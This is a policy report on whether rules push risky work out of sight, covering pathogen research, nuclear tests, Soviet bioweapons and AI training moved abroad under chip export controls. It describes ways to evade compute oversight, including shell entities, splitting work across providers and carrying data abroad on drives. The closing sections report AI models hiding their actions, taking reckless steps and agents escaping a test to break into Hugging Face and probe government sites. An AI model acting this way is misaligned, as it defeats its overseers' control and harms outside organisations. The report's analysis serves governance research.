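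The pause covered only federal money, so a laboratory with a private or foreign sponsor could carry on. There is no comparison like Hanna's to show whether the research moved. Twenty-one projects are too few for statistics, and there is no full count of similar work elsewhere that would show an increase. The documented effects are that some experiments stopped or were delayed, and others received exemptions.

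The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China received NIH money for coronavirus research through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, under a grant that began in mid-2014, several months before the pause. This timing is evidence against some critics' claim that the pause pushed the research there. The documented problems were with what the pause covered and how promptly results were reported. NIH officials decided in 2016 that the planned experiments fell outside the pause. NIH had a legal right to EcoHealth's results, but in 2021 it said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which infected mice became sicker than expected.

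Officials did not always disclose the research they permitted, either. Under the new review process, they approved two bird-flu projects without announcing the approvals, and the public learned of them from journalists in 2019.

### Nuclear tests that went underground

The clearest case of displacement in weapons policy was one the negotiators expected. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. All three moved their testing underground and continued for decades. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground.

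The ban exempted underground tests largely because they were hard to detect from a distance. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from its fallout, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake without visiting the site. The two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

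The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty pushed nuclear testing underground. Far less fallout reached the public, so by that measure the treaty did not backfire. But it did little to slow the arms race, and rivals could no longer study each other's weapons by collecting debris from the air.

France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Both wanted their own weapons anyway, so the treaty did not displace testing to them. Their tests show that powerful countries can keep to a partial rule for years while others ignore it, which seems unlikely on Belrose's account of a partial pause. It helped that the signatories gave up very little, because they could test underground instead and already knew how.

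### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but outsiders could not prove it for more than a decade. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues eventually mapped where the victims had been and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described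 the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had acknowledged it in 1992.

The deception is beyond dispute, but the treaty's role in it is less certain. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before the convention and might have expanded the programme without it. The ban clearly gave officials a reason to use civilian laboratories as cover, so it made the work less visible, whether or not it changed the amount. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. This is close to the honour system that Karnofsky fears, with the United States in the position of the careful developer.

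### What predicts displacement

Four features of a rule and its target account for most of the differences between these cases: what the rule costs, how easily the activity can move, whether a close substitute falls outside the rule, and how easily outsiders can detect a breach. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Rule | Cost to those it binds | Mobility | Substitute outside the rule | Ease of detection | Result |
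|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air rules | About 2% of production costs | Low for existing plants | Other counties, foreign plants | High | Nearly all stayed |
| European carbon market | Low, with free permits | Low for existing plants, higher for new ones | Foreign suppliers | High | Most stayed, some new investment moved |
| Bank rules | Substantial | High for loans that lenders can sell on | Shadow banks | High | A large share moved but stayed visible |
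| Disclosure to investors | Heavy for small companies | No move needed | Trading without filing | High for the exit, low for what follows | A few hundred went dark |
| Pause on virus experiments | Loss of federal funding | Low | Exempt work, other sponsors | Low outside funded laboratories | Some stopped; displacement unknown |
| 1963 test ban | Low | High | Underground tests | High in the air, lower underground | Moved underground |
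| Ban on biological weapons | The whole activity | No move needed | Laboratories with a civilian purpose | Very low | Soviet programme went dark |

The cost of a rule is a weaker predictor of whether industry moves elsewhere than the debate about AI suggests. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the American industries with the highest pollution-control costs were also the hardest to move. Among polluting industries that could move easily, higher costs did raise imports. A very expensive rule can therefore displace little if the industries that pay for it can't easily move.

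The burden of regulation on AI developers depends almost entirely on the type of rule. A disclosure duty would cost a frontier developer a far smaller share of its spending than the roughly 2 percent of production costs that American manufacturers spent on environmental compliance. A pause would stop it from building its next model and perhaps end its lead. None of the pollution studies covers a rule that stopped companies from making their main product, so the small displacement they found is relevant to disclosure and light licensing but provides very little evidence about a pause.

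Some parts of AI training are harder to move abroad than others. A large data centre is as hard to move as a steelworks, and its power supply may be harder to replace. But a developer can copy the finished model to another country in hours, and researchers can work remotely on rented chips, as Belrose expects. The behaviour of the multinationals Hanna studied suggests that developers with data centres in several countries would expand those the rule doesn't cover before building new ones.

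AI probably resembles mortgage lending most in having close substitutes. If one country's developers had to stop, foreign rivals already have models nearly as good, and many customers could switch to them in an afternoon. If a rule covers only released models, domestic developers could also deploy models internally instead of releasing them.

Ease of detection mostly affects what form displacement takes. Shadow banks and underground nuclear test sites were legal, so nobody had to hide them. The Soviet Union had to hide its Biopreparat laboratories, and could do so because a laboratory for vaccines looks much like one for weapons. Frontier training is easier to detect than germ research because it needs a huge building and a lot of electricity. But from outside, a data centre that trains a banned model looks like one that answers customers' questions, so it is more like the Soviet laboratories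 than an atmospheric nuclear test.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The economic studies average over hundreds or thousands of companies, but only a handful do frontier training, so it would be strange to expect a displaced share of 0.6 percent. The share would be close to zero if no major developer left and large if one did, unless that developer moved only some of its training. Even then, the choice would be made by a few executives, whose decisions can't be predicted from an average.

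A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, so a climate rule does some good as long as leakage stays below 100 percent. With AI, a single displaced project might pose most of the danger, so a rule could leave most of the danger in place even if it displaced few projects.

Another difference is that models can be copied. A factory that moves to Mexico leaves Ohio, but a developer can send a copy of a model abroad and keep the original at home. A regulator who counted the models in the country would see no change, and the copy abroad would add to the original work rather than replace it.

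Most of these studies also leave out governments that want the activity for themselves. No state needed a secret supply of cement or mortgages, but several may want a secret supply of advanced AI. The two weapons treaties are better guides to that case. Countries broadly complied with the test ban, which they could verify and which still allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban, which prohibited the whole activity and which nobody could verify. A treaty against large training runs would also prohibit the whole activity, and whether other countries could verify it depends on how well anyone can detect a hidden training run.

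Finally, we know only about the hidden work that someone exposed. Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the convention opened for signature, and for most of that time a careful count of Soviet violations would have found only one suspicious anthrax outbreak, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

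## Whether AI training has moved, and whether it could be hidden

No government has yet paused frontier training, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to the strictest kind of rule. So far, companies have mostly threatened to leave without doing so, or kept products out of Europe for a time. The one large exception is that American export controls on chips led Chinese companies to train models in other countries. Outsiders' attempts to follow that work are some of the best evidence on whether a developer could hide a training run.

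### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the current draft "would be overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules were not up for bargaining. Two days after making the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, as DW reported in *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

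Altman had also said he'd heard that the draft would be "pulled back", so he may never have expected to act on the threat. The draft changed before it became law, and OpenAI kept selling in Europe. He was threatening only to withdraw a product, and because OpenAI trained its models in the United States, leaving the European market would not have moved any training.

California is a better place to look because several frontier developers have their headquarters there. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, and OpenAI warned that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that warning was never tested. Leaving might not have helped developers much, since the bill's sponsor said it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

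California then passed SB 53, a milder law focused on disclosure. OpenAI had asked the governor to let companies meet federal or European standards instead. When the law took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Meta were still headquartered in the state. Almost anyone would have predicted this for a cheap disclosure requirement, including most people who fear that a pause would push training elsewhere.

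These cases give some reason to discount threats to leave, but less than they seem to. When a threat works, lawmakers soften or drop the rule, so the developer never carries it out. In most of the cases where developers stayed, the rule had therefore become easier to comply with.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have sometimes kept AI products away from Europeans. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and it launched a limited version there in March 2025. Later in 2024, Meta also released models that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

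Neither decision counts as regulatory flight. Meta was already training its models in the United States and continued to do so. Europeans got a product late or not at all, but researchers elsewhere could still study it, so the world lost little visibility. The dispute over the assistant did concern training, but Meta responded by temporarily leaving out the disputed data. Moving the training run would not have helped, because European data protection law can apply to data even after it leaves Europe.

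Withheld products are better evidence about market access than about where training happens. Meta showed that it could go without European customers for some products for some months. It then returned to the European market, which fits the view that access is worth a fair amount of compliance.

### Chinese companies that train abroad

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls applied to shipments of chips, so for years a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

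Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. They typically leased space from non-Chinese owners. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made specially for China.

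A company can move a training run abroad without relocating its staff or building anything. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to bring the finished model home. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because big changes would be difficult once they had left.

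In a far bigger deal, ByteDance was arranging in March 2026 to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access to foreign data centres would provide about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, as UA.News reported in *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

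A quarter is a large share to have moved, closer to the shift in American mortgage lending than to the fraction of a percent that clean-air rules moved. But it is a share of all computing, not just training. Chinese companies also use foreign data centres to serve foreign customers, and would rent some of that capacity even if there were no export controls. On the other hand, they increasingly use Chinese chips to answer users' requests and save Nvidia's for training, so the share of frontier training that moved could be higher than a quarter.

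DeepSeek mostly trained its models in China. It had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the export controls took effect, and it worked with Huawei, China's leading chip designer, on domestic alternatives. Training on a client's private data also had to stay in China, because companies may not take such data out of the country.

Export controls deprive a developer of chips, whereas a safety rule such as a pause would leave it with all its chips and forbid one use of them. A Chinese company that went to Malaysia wanted chips and did not object to being watched while it used them. Still, a company escaping a pause would take much the same practical steps, renting hardware abroad and operating it from home, as Belrose predicted in 2023. A departing developer may therefore need only to lease hardware, although supporters of strict rules say it would have to find chips, power and staff elsewhere.

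The size of the lease is the main obstacle. Chinese developers could make do with clusters of tens of thousands of chips because they had no better option. An American developer used to several hundred thousand chips would struggle to rent that many at short notice, especially from companies that didn't want to anger the US government.

### What happened when the United States closed the gap

BIS extended the controls to remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were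 already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would need about a year to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. ByteDance's Malaysian plan was about a hundred times the limit.

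The rule also adds together "linked" data centres that share work, so a customer can't avoid it just by spreading a job over neighbouring buildings. And it covers foreign computing power used to train a model that someone else then supplies to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Early reports suggest the rule has had an effect. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, another Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, bankers began reconsidering a loan for chips that ByteDance planned to rent, and an analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis expected the rule to end most remote access by Chinese developers. Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu might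 be delayed until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

These are forecasts from the rule's first few weeks, and some come from anonymous sources with an interest in the outcome. American companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, which could also cause delays. But if the forecasts are roughly right, a government may be able to reverse the displacement of training by extending a rule to the place where the work has gone, provided that the work still depends on something the government controls.

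The United States took four years, or several generations of frontier models, to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. The Biden administration tried to limit chip sales country by country in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the limits. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it did not become law. BIS had backed the bill, apparently believing that it needed new powers, so WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule.

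Some of the training may now move again. Chinese companies have been looking for data centres in the United States and Europe to use through local entities with no obvious ties to China. They can apparently still lease openly inside the United States, a loophole noted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. American officials would probably find a training run in Texas easier to examine than one in Malaysia, so moving training to the United States could let them see more of it.

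Huawei will have to make up most of the shortfall. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Egan and Heim warned in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a blanket ban on cloud access could lead China to concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere. If training moved to Chinese chips, American companies would lose customers and Washington would lose information. A foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips has an American supplier, a lender and an operator, all of whom keep records, while a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips may leave no records outside China.

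### Why companies build where they do

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation than regulatory flight for new data centres in the Gulf. It models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries, and finds that the time it takes to get the site running matters most.

| Change to a US data centre worth about $10 billion | Loss in value |
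|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it opens. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's main scenario, so cheap power alone is a weak reason to build abroad. Subsidies have to be very large to change the result, since most of the spending is on chips and servers that cost much the same everywhere.

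The United Arab Emirates comes first in the ranking mainly because a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. War with Iran could easily cancel this advantage. A six-month delay, with higher building and insurance costs, would put the Emirates slightly behind the United States, and a longer war would drop it to sixth.

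The model doesn't include safety rules as a factor, so it can't prove that they have no influence, but it explains the pattern without them. The AI Act applies in both Finland and Germany, yet Finland is near the top of the ranking and Germany is at the bottom. The Act also covers models trained elsewhere and sold in Europe, so a developer can't avoid it by building in Texas. Both facts weaken the case for blaming the Act for Europe's share of the world's high-performance AI computing, which is less than 5 percent. In the United States, fast projects are mostly in places like Texas and not in California, and permits and power are likelier reasons for that than SB 53.

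These figures give some idea of how expensive a rule must be before it affects where companies build. A disclosure duty that cost $5 million a year would come to $60 million over twelve years, about the same as one month's delay to a single 100-megawatt site. A company would be foolish to move to avoid that cost, unless moving also got it running sooner. A licence that delayed a training run for a year would be a stronger reason to move, although the developer could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

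### What a large run gives away

Whether a rule drives training out of sight depends partly on how hard anyone looks for it. The largest AI data centres use enormous amounts of power. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. By Belfield's comparison, that is as much electricity as a city of nearly 200,000 people uses. By December 2025, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and using more than 200 megawatts for computing.

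A site like that needs land, permits, cooling equipment and either a large grid connection or its own power station. The first phase at Abilene took 13 months, and even a much faster project would give some warning to a government that watches construction and power contracts. Generating electricity on site would keep a data centre out of the grid operator's records, but the generators and their fuel supply are also hard to hide. Foreign sites can be studied from abroad. Epoch AI, working from outside China, estimated that a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

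Smaller training runs are harder to notice. The table uses Epoch AI's formula for power draw and assumes H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 138 MW | 3 days | 1 month |

A training run that crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP fits in a 14-megawatt site, an ordinary size for a data centre. Newer chips need even less power for the same work. Site size is therefore a poor way to detect runs near the thresholds in existing laws, though it works well for the very largest runs. Modelling published in 2026 also suggests that developers could spread training across sites with some loss of efficiency, which would weaken rules that rely on spotting large sites.

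Construction gives no warning if the developer uses an existing data centre. A company can switch chips from answering customers to training a new model without changing the building, and a new tenant can move in without anyone outside noticing. This is roughly what happened in Southeast Asia. The bank Natixis estimated that Chinese companies owned or rented 32 percent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. The public therefore didn't know who was renting nearly a third of the capacity, even though the American government was watching the region closely.

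Chip purchases should be easier to follow, since few companies make the best chips. Individual sales leave traces. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The likely range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the estimated 660,000. A single site with 660,000 H100s would draw about 910 megawatts, almost as much as Colossus 2.

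The missing chips were scattered, which probably helps explain how so many disappeared. Their loss is still discouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a rule on training by counting chips. The United States had strong reasons to look, a single dominant supplier to question and criminal penalties to threaten, and it still lost track of enough chips for several frontier training runs. A better tracking system would help with chips sold from now on, but it would do little about those already missing.

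People are often the best source. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times about Alibaba and ByteDance, and people involved described the suitcases of hard drives. A frontier run also needs engineers, data centre staff, suppliers and lenders, any of whom may talk, though it may take them a while. The company with the suitcases started using the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, and the Wall Street Journal published its account in June 2025. In that time, a developer could have trained a model, used it internally and started on the next.

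DeepSeek tells the public more about its training than most American developers do, but accounts of the hardware it used are unconfirmed and differ. Sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek trained in China, using chips stockpiled before the export bans. A former OpenAI researcher later claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Both accounts could be true if they refer to different models.

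### Checking cloud customers

A cloud provider is in a better position than a satellite or a customs officer, because it already measures what its customers use in order to bill them. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make use of this with a version of the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before renting out a very large amount of computing power, the provider confirms who the customer is.
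2. It adds up the customer's chip-hours and converts them into FLOP.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it keeps detailed records and reports any customer that fits a high-risk profile set by the government.
4. The government can tell it to refuse or cut off a customer.

The conversion in the second step is simple. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of top speed, that is about 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the European threshold. The provider can't tell from the bill how fast the chips ran, but it can set an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP by assuming they ran at top speed.

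In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues thought that cloud providers could probably develop ways to tell a large training run from other work without reading the customer's files, using technical data they mostly already have. This is very hard to do from outside the data centre. With these methods, providers could check whether developers' reports to the government were accurate and refuse service to unlicensed developers.

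A cloud provider can also cut off a customer the same day, whereas a government that allows a chip to be sold abroad has little control over it once it reaches another country. For this reason Egan and Heim preferred monitored cloud access to a ban. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that estimates of China's computing power will stay very uncertain until the US government can see who rents from cloud providers.

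The main weakness is that a developer can avoid the checks by renting from a provider in a country without them, and Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. A developer could also split its work between providers so that each sees only a part, which is why Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate.

Providers may not want to find anything, either. The company with the suitcases first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its dealers began stricter audits, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The data centre would have carried out the customer check that it was helping the company to avoid. One possible reason is that losing a big tenant could be ruinous. In one cost model cited by Natixis, a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt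 has to be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs.

The American rule of November 2026 deals with some of this by making the chip supplier responsible too. A supplier has to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Providers in other countries have to cooperate because they want American chips, even if their own governments require nothing. That leverage will shrink if Huawei or anyone else offers a good substitute.

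The rule targets Chinese customers, however, not American developers trying to escape an American safety law. One provision would still help a little. It lets American companies take advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil without the new licence, as long as the supplier reports each delivery to BIS every month, including the chip type, quantity and end user. Officials would therefore learn of a sudden expansion in Malaysia, but not what the company was training there.

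Customer checks also do little about developers that own their data centres. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, for example, so there is no outside provider to report what it trains there. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to companies that supply their own computing power, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

### Seeing a run and knowing what it produces

Even a perfect customer check would miss most of what matters for safety. Heim and colleagues say that without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't currently find out what data the customer is training on or whether it has run a particular safety test. Future hardware might let a developer prove this without revealing its secrets, but that needs more research.

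The limitation is more serious for some rules than for others. To enforce a cap on training compute, officials need to know who is training and how much compute they are using, and cloud records can show both. A licence that requires dangerous-capability tests and good security is much harder to enforce from outside, because someone has to examine the model, talk to the staff and read the results. Pauses and caps are therefore the easiest training rules to police from a distance, but they also give developers the most reason to hide their training.

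The distinction also matters for the break-even calculation. Power contracts, trade records and cloud accounts can help to estimate the displaced share, but they are of very little help in estimating how dangerous the displaced work is, which was already the least certain number. An official who learned that a developer had moved a 10^26 FLOP run to Malaysia would know its approximate size and perhaps its owner. Unless the developer chose to disclose more, the official would be as uncertain as before about whether the team there was careful and what the model could do.

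A government has far more power over a training run within its own borders, since it can send inspectors, demand documents and protect employees who report violations. It would probably find the largest sites, and it could find most big cloud customers if the law required providers to identify them. A domestic developer is therefore unlikely to be able to hide that it trains frontier models, but it can easily withhold information about what those models do after training.

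## What already happens out of sight inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in California, used powerful models for weeks before the public heard of them, and some of those models attacked other organisations during tests. People who compare a regulated developer with a secret or foreign one tend to assume that outsiders can see the regulated one fairly well. If outsiders already see little inside a law-abiding company, a rule that drives work elsewhere reduces visibility less than its critics fear. A rule that keeps models inside companies for longer could be the bigger problem. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards on risky uses inside companies as well as on public releases.

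### From internal use to announcement

The clearest date for the start of internal use comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. An accidental leak had already revealed the model in late March, according to *Claude Mythos*, a blog post by the developer alexcloudstar (2026).

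That starting date is a little late, because it marks the beginning of widespread use, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. The people training the model had worked with it before then. Kokotajlo guessed three to nine months, counting from when a capability first exists, so the 42 days don't contradict his guess.

*Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post about Anthropic's model, quotes a passage saying that the company's staff came to use the model broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide what they had done. The public could read about this only afterwards, though some outsiders knew more because Anthropic had given the model to external testers, including government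 organisations. The company's latest risk report, where it is supposed to tell the public how dangerous its models are, had covered no model more capable than the previous one, Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before Astra became widely available to staff, but doesn't give a starting date for either. The public knew of the model by 1 August, when the programmer Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to work on ten long-standing problems. It released Astra on 3 September, so internal use lasted at least 33 days, and probably much longer, because the ten proofs had to be found before the paper came out.

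Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The effort began on 1 September, according to The Rundown AI, and Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes OpenAI as calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". So OpenAI was already using a better model when it began selling Astra, its best public one. The better model was still unreleased on 6 October, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

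| Model | In internal use | Public first heard | Offered to outside users | Gap before the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February | Late March (leak); 7 April (announcement) | Selected partners, from 7 April | About a month to the leak, 42 days to the announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before August; start date missing | By 1 August | From 3 September | Unknown |
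| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September; start date missing | 8 September | Still unreleased on 6 October | At least 7 days |
| OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face breach | By 11 July; start date missing | After 20 July | Never intended for release | At least 9 days |

OpenAI has repeatedly revealed internal models by announcing their mathematical results. In February it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, and in May OpenAI (2026) announced that another unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Outsiders learn from these announcements that a stronger model exists. But the company chooses the examples, and Willison noticed that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried without success. Mathematical results also don't show which company systems the model can reach or how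 closely anyone supervises it.

The last model in the table is the hardest kind to learn about. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. Outsiders heard of it because it had the main role in a break-in at another company.

### What developers no longer publish

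The broadest measure of what developers publish is an annual score out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. This doesn't mean that the average company became 18 points more secretive, because the index had become harder, with new questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and had scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

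Among the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second to fifth and sixth, while the Israeli developer AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two places, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Specific lapses contributed to the lower scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* recounts that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

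Much of the information about how AI companies train their models was never public in the first place. Companies scored poorly on transparency about training data in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and training compute is another of the industry's least transparent areas.

Only a small part of the newest system cards covers training. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and roughly one page describes the training data and process. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. OpenAI describes how it trained Astra in two short paragraphs and gives no compute figure. Most of both documents is about how the finished model behaves in tests. Readers therefore learn a fair amount about the dangers each company looked for, but almost nothing that would help them estimate how fast the next model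 will improve.

Binding AI rules can't have caused most of this. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute, data and training method in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 came out in spring 2025, before the AI Act's duties on developers of such models took effect that August and before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. The expectation of regulation doesn't explain it well either, because Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same prospect in the same city, yet one rose in the rankings while the other fell.

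Competition explains the pattern better, since training details help a rival far more than safety test results do. Security is a good reason to hide the details of a valuable algorithm but a weaker one for hiding where the training text came from. Copyright law probably also discourages developers from listing their sources, since a list would help anyone who wants to sue them. So the law can make training less visible, though legislators didn't write copyright law with frontier AI in mind.

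### The incidents of 2026

Accidents are a good test of visibility because companies don't choose when they happen. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the agents ran on a pre-release model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

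The dates below come from four 2026 sources: OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected or a government knew | When the public learned |
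|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July; exact date unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 tries to attack a real software project during a British government test | July | Unclear | The British testers ran the test; date of discovery unclear | Full analyses on 23 October |
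| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September; exact date unclear | Unclear | By 25 September |

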